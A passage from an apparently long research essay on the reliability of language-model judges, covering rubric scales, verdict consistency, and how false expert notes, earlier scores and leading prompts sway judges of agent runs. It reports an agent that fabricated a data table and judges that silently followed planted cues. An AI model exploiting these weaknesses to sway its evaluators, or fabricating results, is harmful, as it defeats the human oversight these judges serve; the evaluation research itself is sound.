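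Reversal didn't affect all criteria equally. Six of the seven judges were most stable when scoring whether a summary was consistent with its source, which they could check against the text. They were less stable on coherence and relevance, where the standard is less definite. On BiGGen Bench, scores for answers about other people's beliefs and intentions were among the most affected, and scores for answers that had to stick to a given source were the least. Kim and colleagues suggest that scores are more robust when the judge can check a criterion against something outside its own impression. They treat this as a hypothesis because safety scores were strongly affected despite fairly explicit criteria, and reasoning scores were fairly stable.

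Judging whether an agent weighed contrary evidence fairly is more like rating coherence than checking a claim against a source, so the scores may depend a lot on the form of the rubric. The rubric suggested earlier for discounted evidence also gives its highest score to the most suspicious reasoning. High scores more often mean good work, so a judge could apply this rubric less consistently. Nobody has tested either point on confirmation bias.

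To reduce the effect of scale direction, Kim and colleagues averaged the score from the normal scale with the score from the reversed scale, after converting the latter back. This brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. For GPT-4o-mini on BiGGen Bench, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.36. But averaging any two runs can help by cancelling random variation, so they also compared this method with averaging two normal runs and with averaging two reversed runs. In 20 comparisons, mixing the directions was never clearly better than both alternatives. Researchers who mix directions don't have to choose one, but the errors from the two directions may not cancel.

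### Choosing the range of numbers

A wider scale lets a judge make finer distinctions, but the judge must also decide what separates a 63 from a 67. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. It allowed fractions on all three, so a judge could be equally precise on each.

Six judges scored 5,497 items from six benchmarks on different scales. If changing the scale changed only the units, a judge that gave 4 out of 5 would give 80 out of 100. The judges came close to this on toxicity, moral choices and the similarity of two sentences. They were much less consistent on open-ended chat answers from MT-Bench, where the intraclass correlation between a judge's scores on different scales averaged 0.74 and was only 0.48 for Mistral-7B. This correlation equals 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one set of scores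 is consistently higher than the other.

Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on every scale. Their average scores agreed with the judges' average scores best on the scale of 0 to 5:

| Scale | Agreement within the human panel | Agreement within the judge panel | Agreement between the two panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
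| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The researchers recommend a 0 to 5 scale, but its advantage over 0 to 100 is small. An agreement of 0.853 on 150 items has a rough 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.89, though scoring the same items on every scale makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that interval. The best scale was 0 to 5 for four benchmarks, 0 to 10 for MT-Bench and 0 to 100 for sentence similarity, but each of these results is based on only 25 items.

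Some of the change may have come from the people, who also used the different scales. The six men among the students agreed with one another less on the 0-to-10 scale than on the other two, while the six women were about equally consistent on the 0-to-5 and 0-to-10 scales. A scale can therefore fail because people use it inconsistently, even if the judge applies it well.

### Repeatable scores that people disagree with

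The judges in this last study agreed with one another more on the 0-to-10 scale than on the other two, but they agreed least with people on that scale. Although the difference in agreement among the judges was tiny, the result illustrates why consistent scores are weak evidence that a rubric works.

A judge's error on a given trace has a part that recurs on every run and a part that varies. If the typical sizes of these are B and E, and the varying parts are independent, averaging m runs leaves a typical error of

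√(B² + E² / m).

Suppose the recurring error B is 0.8 points and the random error E is 0.4. One run then has a typical error of 0.89 points, and the average of ten runs has an error of 0.81. Averaging removes most of the random error but leaves the recurring error unchanged. A judge with no random error would give the same score every time and still be off by 0.8 points.

GPT-4o-mini came close to this in the reversal experiment. It repeated 90% of its scores on SummEval, more than most of the other judges, but agreed with people the least of the seven. Gemma had the most repeatable scores and also agreed with people the most, so a researcher can't tell from repeatability alone whether a judge agrees with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result by Tiwari from September 2026, in which two small judges gave highly repeatable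 scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

The agreement between panels also allows a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement with people is random. If random error were the only problem, two panels with reliabilities of 0.957 and 0.944 should agree with each other at about

√(0.957 × 0.944) ≈ 0.95.

The actual figure was 0.85. Most of the remaining gap must come from judges and people consistently scoring items differently, so adding more judges like these six would hardly reduce it. On the summaries alone, the same calculation gives about 0.73, but the actual agreement was 0.58.

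DeShong and colleagues found that judges can score the same responses quite differently under the same written rubric. They used five judges to score feedback from two small models they had trained to coach dental hygiene students. For one model's 200 responses, the average correctness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 out of 1, depending on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same correctness score to only 44% of the responses, although the rubric described each of its five levels. No dental expert graded the feedback, and each judge scored it once, so the study doesn't measure the judges' accuracy or repeatability.

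The study also contains two examples of consistency that isn't very informative. When the three judges that ran on the researchers' own hardware failed to return a usable score, rerunning them produced the same failures. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of the six sets it scored. Scoring those sets again would probably give perfect or near-perfect agreement, but a researcher couldn't use the scores to tell better responses from worse ones.

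Responses with an obvious defect offer a better check. In this study, 35 responses hit the length limit, and nearly all had run on into repeated, unrelated or made-up text. All five judges gave these responses lower scores for instruction-following. But Granite-4.2-30B gave them an average of 0.98 for relevance, almost as high as its average for the other responses, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly higher than the others for completeness. A researcher could test a rubric for confirmation bias in the same way, by deleting the sentence in which an agent reports a contrary result and seeing whether the judge's score falls.

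### Whether the verdict follows the criteria

Many rubrics ask for scores on several criteria and then for an overall verdict. A reader would expect the criteria to account for the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the extent to which they do so schematic adherence. They measure it by finding the formula that best predicts the overall verdict o from the criterion scores f₁ to fₖ:

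o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + βₖfₖ + error.

They then calculate

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²,

where ô is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. They also try a formula that includes squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way, and keep the higher R². An R² of 1 means that the criterion scores fully determine the verdict.

For example, suppose a judge gives five traces verdicts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and criterion scores of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2. The best formula for predicting the verdicts from the criterion scores gives 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 4.5. R² is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, so 10% of the variation in verdicts is unexplained. That 10% comes from the traces that got the same criterion score but different verdicts.

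Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Each judge compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The criterion scores left 26% of the variation in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning on (about 60% with it off). DeepSeek-R1-32B did worst, with 71% unexplained when reasoning was on and around 90% when it was off.

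These judges are fairly old, and the figures don't all reflect a failure to follow the rubric. The researchers prompted the judge to consider how much each criterion should matter for the type of question. A judge that gave correctness more weight for mathematics and style more weight for poems would be following that instruction, but a single formula for all questions couldn't fully predict its verdicts. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract a judge's answer, which adds verdicts unrelated to the criteria.

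A high R² can be misleading too. The judge gave all its scores in one reply, so it could have based all five criterion scores on a general impression of the answer. The criteria would then predict the verdict perfectly but add no information. Something like this may have happened here, because the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Better answers may be better in several ways at once, but conciseness and safety seem unlikely to go together nearly every time.

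A judge of reasoning traces could have the same problem. Suppose it gives separate scores for whether an agent mentioned contrary evidence, tested its explanation and adjusted its confidence. If it bases all three on one overall judgment of the trace, the report will appear to contain three findings when it has only one. A researcher could check for this by deleting only the agent's test from a trace and seeing whether the other two scores stay the same.

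### The case for smaller questions

Supporters of rubrics can accept these results but attribute them to overly broad questions. A judge that scores fairness from 1 to 5 must decide what happened in the trace, how serious it was, and which number matches that seriousness. Supporters would split the criterion into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the trace mention the missing precipitate?", so that the judge has no adjacent levels to confuse and there is no numerical scale to reverse.

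Each answer would also need a quotation, as Ríos-García and colleagues required for each label. This should help most with criteria that depend on what the text contains, and it fits the finding that judges were more stable when they could compare a summary with its source.

A program would compute the overall score with a fixed rule, such as counting the checks passed. The judge would no longer choose the verdict, so schematic adherence would be perfect by construction. If a trace's score changed between runs, the researcher could see which answer had changed.

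Finally, supporters would calibrate the result against human scores. People score a sample of traces, and researchers use part of the sample to choose the weights or the passing mark and the rest to test that choice. They can also drop any check on which the judge and people disagree too often, which they couldn't do with a single broad score. *BiasTrace* removed two of its eight labels for this reason.

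These steps are strong evidence that we know what a score means, but weaker evidence that the score is right, because each step leaves some errors uncorrected.

Judges can apply different standards even when the question is yes-or-no. In the dental study, the judges answered "yes" or "no" on whether each response contained an invented or unsupported claim. For one of the two coaching models, Granite-4.2-30B flagged 4.5% of the responses and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39%. Both judges had the same definition, but GPT-6.1 Sol evidently applied it much more strictly.

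Percentage agreement can also rise just because there are fewer possible answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer to the yes-or-no question for 80.5% of responses, compared with 44% for the five-level correctness score. But Cohen's kappa for the yes-or-no question, calculated from the published flag rates, is only about 0.47, and the rank correlation between the two judges was slightly lower for that question (0.51) than for correctness (0.58). Because the two criteria differ, this comparison doesn't show that splitting makes agreement worse, but it does show that a higher percentage of agreement isn't evidence of improvement.

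Adding questions also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge answers each of four checks correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right for only 66% of traces. A rule that passes a trace only if it passes every check would wrongly fail about a third of the traces that should pass. Adding up the answers instead makes a single mistake matter less, but it lets a pass on an easy check make up for a failure on an important one. The researcher has to decide which of these problems is acceptable, and that decision is part of the judgment about fairness.

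When Feuer and colleagues had a judge score each criterion separately instead of all at once, the scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. A passing mark calibrated in one format may therefore not work in the other.

Calibration works well when a judge is consistently too strict or too lenient. If it scores every trace half a point too low, adding half a point fixes the problem. But adding a constant or stretching the scale can't fix a judge that ranks a biased trace above a fair one. Changing the weights of the separate checks might, if the judge's answers to those checks contain the necessary information. Calibration also requires reliable human scores. The law students who scored legal reasoning from 1 to 5 agreed so little that calibrating a judge to any one of them would mostly have fitted it to that student's habits.

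### Mistakes that judges share

Some systems use several judges, or pair a judge with a cheaper model that makes only a yes-or-no decision, and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. This helps if the models make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong about 20% of traces and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10%. But if they are wrong about the same traces, the majority will still be wrong about 20%, and all three will agree on every error.

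If judges share errors, a confidence score based on their agreement would be highest for the cases that most need human review. The gap between the two panels in the study of number ranges suggests that language models share such errors, at least when judged against people's scores. Using a different type of model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it may have learned from similar data or do poorly on the same cases.

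Disagreement between judges is more useful because it can point to cases an expert should check. In the dental study, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 responses for invented claims when none of the other four judges did. It may have been too strict, or it may have caught real errors. DeShong and colleagues couldn't tell which without an expert, so they plan to include these cases in an expert review. A reviewer should also check some cases on which all the judges agreed, since a mistake they all made would appear only there.

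### One score or four checks

If a rubric asks for a rating from 1 to 5 on whether an agent "handled contrary evidence fairly", one judge might give the original silver trace a 2 because the agent never tested its explanation, and another might give it a 4 because the agent openly reported the missing precipitate. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell that the judges read the same facts but applied different standards.

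Four yes-or-no checks make this clearer:

| Check | What the judge can quote | Answer for the silver trace |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trace report the contrary result? | The sentence about the missing precipitate | Yes |
| Does the agent give a specific reason for discounting it? | "Probably too dilute" | Yes |
| Does a further test, or evidence already in the trace, support that reason? | A test on a concentrated sample, or earlier results from similar samples | No |
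| Is the agent's remaining confidence no higher than the evidence allows? | The stated confidence, if there is one, but no passage that settles the question | Depends on how often samples containing silver are too weak |

Both judges should now answer the first three questions the same way. They may still disagree on the last, as the two human readers of this trace did, because the text doesn't show how common weak samples are.

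Splitting the criterion therefore separates the disagreement from the facts but doesn't settle it. On a simulated bench with known error rates, a program can calculate the right confidence, and the judge only has to find the agent's stated confidence. In real research, often nobody knows the right confidence, and the judge has to estimate it or report that it can't.

The checks also need a "not applicable" answer, so that an agent that drops its hypothesis doesn't lose points for not giving a reason. The last check needs to count for more than the others when the answers are combined. If all four count equally, an agent that reports a damning result, offers a specific excuse and cites some weak support for it can score three out of four while remaining far too confident. If the last check decides the verdict, the others mainly help a reader see how the agent went wrong.

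The first three checks would probably be more stable than a single fairness score, because the judge can compare them with the text. This is an inference, since none of the experiments on rubric form used a rubric for confirmation bias. Kim and colleagues note that their method still needs testing on yes-or-no verdicts. These verdicts could have their own version of the direction problem, as a judge may give contradictory answers to "Does the trace mention the result?" and "Does the trace omit the result?"

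A researcher could compare the single score with the four checks on the matched traces described earlier, which contain the same excuse for a missing precipitate but different evidence about whether samples are usually weak. A judge would score each trace twice with each rubric, then again with the numbers reversed and the questions reworded. If the four checks gave more repeatable results but were no better at separating the justified excuse from the unjustified one, they would have improved reliability but not validity.

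## Confirmation bias in the judge itself

Even with a well-worded rubric, a judge can give wrong scores if it leans towards a verdict before it reads the trace. Its prompt often includes other material that suggests a verdict, such as a reviewer's comment, a score from an earlier round or a label from a cheaper model. If the judge interprets the evidence to fit that suggestion, it shows the same confirmation bias it is supposed to detect in other models.

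### A false note from an expert

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested judges that could check the evidence themselves. Each judge received the full record of an agent's run and tools for inspecting the result, such as database queries or web searches, and had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The tasks came from five datasets covering database changes, file organisation, web research, terminal work and software repairs. A separate program determined the right answer.

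Each of the four judges assessed about 980 runs three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the three assessments with a note in the prompt. It claimed that an expert had already reviewed the run and had confidently reached the opposite verdict, but it gave no evidence. The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right. The researchers measured the damage with the harmful flip rate:

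harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that became wrong with the note / all verdicts that were correct without it.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Harmful flip rate, all runs together | Harmful flip rate, average of the five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 27% |

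The "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract matches the average for Opus 4.7, which was the most accurate judge without a note but also the most easily swayed by one. Rates for single datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, although the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 produced the runs in the software and terminal datasets, so its low rates there may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

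Some verdicts would have changed without any note, because three new runs can produce a different majority. The paper doesn't report how many. But the expert's note overturned 26% of correct verdicts, while a much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the run, overturned 8%, so chance can't explain most of the effect.

### When deferring to the expert is reasonable

A judge can have good reason to trust an expert. Suppose that experts are right 90% of the time, whether the work is good or bad. If a judge assigns a 99% probability to the agent's success and an expert then reports failure, the probability should drop to about 92%, so the judge should keep its verdict. If the judge starts at 75%, the probability should drop to 25%, and the judge should change its verdict. These judges were right 71% to 76% of the time, so a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy could reasonably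 defer in many cases.

That defence doesn't work for the database migration described earlier. The judge could count the 200 rows, and without the note it was 99% confident that the migration had succeeded. It would be justified in changing its verdict only if the expert were right more than 99% of the time.

The defence also fails when the note changes how a judge reads the evidence. In one web research task, the agent cited a film's cast page in a footnote without pasting the link. Without the note, the judge decided that the footnote implied the link and passed the answer, but with the note it treated the same footnote as a failure to provide a link. Each verdict was the same in all three runs. The judge marked down the evidence to fit the expert's verdict, much as the students in the death penalty experiment marked down studies they disagreed with. Had it deferred openly, it would have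 said that the expert might know something it didn't.

Even reasonable deference to an expert is a problem when someone uses the judge to check that expert. The judge's agreement then adds little evidence, because the judge may only be repeating what the expert said.

### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types. In over-trust, the judge investigates about as well as it did without the note and reaches the right conclusion, then reverses it to match the note. In hallucination, it invents evidence or a requirement to support the new verdict. In under-investigation, it stops at the first sign that the note is right and skips a check it made without the note.

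One judge in the second group confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed the run because it thought the "real" test probably looked in another folder, though nothing in the task suggested this. A judge in the third group assessed an analysis of about 300,000 employees. Without a note, it queried the original tables, found that the agent had made up a table of 12 people, and scored the work 25 out of 100. With a note praising the work, it never queried them and gave a score of 95.

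Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful flips by the Opus judge and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6. (The paper calls the Opus judge 4.6 in this part and 4.7 elsewhere.) The two open-weight judges had a more even mix of the three types.

A panel of three models, Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick, assigned these types. To check the panel, three people independently labelled 97 flips without seeing its answers. They agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, and their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The panel matched 74% of these labels, with a kappa of 0.53. Opus 4.7 alone did slightly better, at 77%, while DeepSeek-R1 matched only 34%, about what random guessing would give.

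The panel's main mistake was applying the hallucination label too often. It used the label 26 times in the 97 cases, while the people used it nine times. Over-trust is still the most common failure after this check, and the panel may even have undercounted it. The paper's claim that judges invent evidence most often when a verdict is easy to check is much weaker, because it relies on the panel's hallucination labels for that kind of verdict.

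Harmful flips were more common in runs with more turns for the two Claude judges (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), but less common for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B (−0.27 and −0.12). The researchers conclude that asking the Claude judges to look harder wouldn't solve the problem. But they didn't control how long the judges worked, and harder cases may cause both more turns and more flips. The note can also cause extra work. In the migration run, the judge wrote that the database evidence was clear, said it would reconcile this with the expert's claim, and made three more checks before deferring.

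### Warnings and demands for evidence

The researchers tried four ways to protect Sonnet 4.6. They measured both harmful flips and helpful flips, in which the note was right and the judge corrected a wrong verdict. The last column below is calculated from their results, assuming that the judge starts out right 75% of the time and that a note contradicts every verdict.

| Protection | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Resulting accuracy |
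|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | 74% |
| Page of advice based on the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% | 72% |
| Second pass that overturns a "fail" without specific evidence | 16% | 29% | 70% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | 68% |

The one-line warning worked best, but it also removed more than half of the helpful flips. On these figures, the warning improves accuracy as long as the judge is right in more than 58% of the cases where a note contradicts it. The researchers wrote the warning for this kind of note, so they expect it to do worse against other cues.

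Some of the lost corrections were weak evidence of good judging. Across all four judges, the panel attributed only a third of the helpful flips to better investigation. In one such case, a website had blocked the judge, and only the judge with the note looked for an archived copy, which showed that the agent's claim was false. In 29% of the helpful flips, the judge had deferred to a note that happened to be right.

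Requiring evidence hardly reduced the harmful flips. The checklist made the judge work out what the task required and cite an observation for each requirement. This should catch invented facts, but an over-trusting judge already has the right facts. In the migration example, the judge marked the run as failed under the ordinary prompt, even though five of the six pieces of evidence it listed supported success. The sixth was the expert's claim.

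Rubrics for confirmation bias that require quotations probably have the same weakness. Checking the quotations will catch a judge that invents a passage. But a judge can quote "probably too dilute" as an excuse if it expects the silver trace to be biased, or as a reason if it expects the trace to be sound. The quotation is accurate either way, so checking it wouldn't reveal that the judge's expectation decided the verdict.

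### Earlier scores as anchors

A judge may also see a score from an earlier round, for instance when an agent revises its work until it passes. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores affect new ones. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. One version of the prompt contained only the text and the rubric. Another also identified the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from the range below the passing mark.

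Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The earlier score may not have caused the whole drop, because the prompt also gave the attempt number. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one story, the average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. If the judge had been combining the earlier score with its own assessment, the 1.0 should have lowered the new score more. The researchers used only failing scores, so the study doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise a new one.

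The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these mistakes when it wasn't shown the old label and only 11% when it was. For the other messages, they supplied a wrong label, and GPT-4.1 changed 17 of its 167 correct answers to that label.

A warning to disregard earlier results prevented the average loss of accuracy on the messages. But it didn't help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, where the drop was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Telling the judge to analyse the summary step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the most direct protection is to leave irrelevant earlier results out of the prompt. When a judge scores a trace a second time, the prompt therefore shouldn't include its first score.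 If it does, close agreement between the two scores is poor evidence of reliability.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

A judge's explanation doesn't always reveal what swayed it. In the migration example, the judge wrote that it was deferring to the expert. But Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found no such admissions in *The Silent Judge*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two answers or stories and give a short reason. They added a label to each text about who had written it or when, then swapped the labels.

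GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950. When the researchers swapped the dates, it chose the first answer 42% of the time, so the labels must have changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. The judges also tended to prefer texts labelled as human-written over texts labelled as coming from a language model, and GPT-4o most favoured texts attributed to experts. None of the explanations in the study mentioned a label, and the reasons given were qualities such as clarity and completeness.

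The prompt asked the judges for a brief reason based on the quality of the answers, which discouraged them from mentioning a date. Longer reasoning might have revealed more. Even so, if a judge doesn't mention a cue, that doesn't show that the cue had no effect. The same is true of the written reasoning of the model it assesses.

### Whether reasoning judges are less biased

Researchers disagree about whether a judge that reasons at length before its verdict is harder to sway. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. They added a false claim either that most people preferred the wrong answer or that an authority endorsed it. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points, calculated from their results on four datasets of each kind.

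| Judge | False majority, questions of preference | False authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 21 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 14 |
| R1-70B, based on Llama 3.3 (reasoning) | 28 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 |

With a false majority, both reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning relatives, although one of the paper's headings describes reasoning models as more vulnerable. With a false authority, reasoning seemed to help in the DeepSeek pair and hurt in the Llama pair. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, did best on both measures, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as reasoning.

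Wang and colleagues also found that inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers made the DeepSeek models more likely to choose the second. A judge of reasoning traces with this weakness might give an agent credit for sounding thoughtful, even if the agent never revised its conclusion.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested the small model Qwen3-4B with six kinds of distortion, including a false majority, a longer wrong answer and an irrelevant sentence. The model kept its verdict about 91% of the time with its thinking mode on and 85% with it off.

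Much of this improvement may come from the judge becoming more consistent in general. Without thinking, a false majority changed 13.5% of verdicts, while an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter changed 10.8%. With thinking, the figures fell to 8.2% and 6.2%. The gap between the two was only 2.7 percentage points without thinking and 2.0 with it, so these results don't show that thinking made the judge much better at resisting a suggested verdict.

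Two newer papers also suggest that reasoning has limited benefits. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes cases where reasoning helped judges check steps in mathematics and code, but hurt when it brought in irrelevant considerations. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on 30 tests of cognitive bias. The reasoning models were slightly more biased in all four families, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The models took the tests themselves rather than judging other models, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

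When a judge checks whether an agent discounted evidence, reasoning should help it trace a result through 90 steps or calculate how far the agent's confidence should have fallen. Reasoning may help less when the judge has to decide whether the agent's excuse was good enough, since the judge can also use the extra reasoning to defend the verdict the prompt suggested.

### A trained detector for biased verdicts

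Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a second model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to check a judge's verdicts without changing the judge itself (*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, NeurIPS 2025). The detector reads the question, the possible answers and the judge's choice, then writes an analysis and decides whether the choice was biased. If it finds bias, the judge receives the analysis and chooses again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a set limit.

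To train the detector, the researchers made two versions of each question, one with a feature that might mislead a judge. They counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the plain version and wrong on the altered one. A larger model then wrote analyses of these verdicts, and the detector learned from the roughly 1,670 analyses whose conclusions matched the known labels.

The detector based on an 8-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Much of the gain came from one rather artificial test, in which the right answer was a bare number and the wrong one was a long calculation. On this test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 20% to 92%, and GPT-4o's rose by 20 points. GPT-4o gained only 7 points when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the wrong answer, and 3 when the wrong answers had a more cheerful tone. Swapping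 the order of the answers barely affected accuracy even without the detector, and the detector made little difference on that test.

The detector's training covered biases involving length, order, majority opinion and tone, but not confirmation bias. Of these, the false majority is the most similar to an expert's note. Extending the method to discounted evidence would require many pairs of traces with known correct labels, such as the silver traces with strong and weak samples. The judges in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also much less capable than current models.

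The detector could also introduce bias, because its feedback labels the judge's verdict as wrong and gives reasons for another. Yang and colleagues checked that the detector hadn't just learned to distrust long answers or majority opinions. Anyone who uses such a detector should also test judges with false accusations of bias and count how many correct verdicts they abandon.

### The prompt as a leading question

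A prompt that asks a judge to find confirmation bias also suggests that the bias is there. This is an inference, since none of the studies in this section tested such a prompt, but one experiment by Brown and colleagues was similar. They gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine types of error, and asked which types each run contained. They then added notes about the errors and measured what share of the previously unmarked types the judge now marked. For example, if it marked two of nine types without a note and five with one, it had added three of the remaining seven, or 43%.

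| What the note did | Share of remaining error types added |
|---|---|
| Stated that an expert had found these errors | 65% |
| Told the judge to treat the run as having these errors | 46% |
| Reported that an expert had flagged these errors and asked for a check | 22% to 24% |

Confident wording also had more effect. When the note attributed the errors to an automated checker, the judge added 62% of the remaining error types if the wording was that the run "definitely" had them, and 22% if it was "possibly". Some additions may have been correct, since all the runs had failed and there was no answer key for error types. But the notes were about the same runs, so the large differences in how many types the judge added must come from the wording.

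On four of the five datasets in the main experiment, notes that claimed failure also overturned more correct verdicts than notes that claimed success. On web research, the rates were 53% and 14%. A prompt that leads a judge to expect bias may therefore do more damage than one that leads it to expect good reasoning.

The prompt "Quote the passages where the agent showed confirmation bias" presupposes the bias, much like the notes that stated a fault. "Check whether the agent showed confirmation bias" is milder but still specifies what to look for. A list of warning signs, or a set of examples that all show bias, could have a similar effect. The judge may then mistake an ordinary doubt about a sample for an excuse.

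Naming the bias in the judge's prompt can also help, since a judge told to look for ignored evidence may search a long trace more carefully. If the judge flags more traces after a change of wording, the extra flags could therefore be false alarms, real cases or both. Researchers can tell which only on traces where they already know whether the bias is present.

### How to test a judge's prompt

A researcher can give the same traces to the same judge with three versions of the prompt:

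| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Leading | "Identify where the agent discounted contrary evidence unfairly." |
| Neutral | "For each test result, record what the agent did with it." |
| Reversed | "Identify where the agent gave contrary evidence its proper weight." |

All three versions should use the same definitions and the same standard for how much weight the evidence deserved. With the neutral version, a program can turn the judge's records into a verdict, much as Ríos-García and colleagues' program searched for patterns that their judge was never asked about. The judge should also score each trace twice with each version, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording.

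Reversing a leading prompt can reveal a judge that finds whatever the prompt mentions. Suppose a judge reads 100 traces, each with one contrary result. It finds unfair discounting in 60 with the leading prompt and proper weighting in 65 with the reversed one. At least 25 traces must have received both verdicts, which can't both be right. This test needs no answer key, but it can't show which verdict was wrong.

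The leading version is creating false alarms if it flags many more known clean traces than the other version does. The clean traces should include the controls described earlier, in which the agent had a good reason to discount a result, and traces with no contrary evidence. The researcher also needs traces with known bias, to see how many real cases each version finds.

Here is a made-up example for 100 traces, 20 of them biased:

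| Prompt | Biased traces flagged | Clean traces flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 65% |
| Leading | 17 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 41% |

With the leading prompt, the judge finds two more biased traces than with the neutral one, but also raises 16 more false alarms. That might be acceptable if experts will review every flag, but not if the researcher wants to report how common the bias is. The estimated rate would be 41% with the leading prompt and 23% with the neutral one, when the true rate is 20%.

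Each clean trace gets both prompts, so the researcher can focus on those whose label changes. If 24 clean traces are flagged only with the leading prompt and six only with the neutral one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 700 tries. A similar number of changes in each direction would suggest that the judge is inconsistent rather than biased.

The researcher should repeat the test with a judge from another model family. This matters most when the first judge is related to the agent, as in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues. If only one judge reacts to the leading prompt, the researcher can use the other or change the wording.

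Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence, because different models can share a bias. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of five judges preferred stories from a reasoning model 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 58.0% of the time. Three of the five judges used the same underlying model, but all five showed the preference. The second judge therefore also needs to score the clean and biased traces, so that the researcher can compare both judges with known answers as well as with each other.
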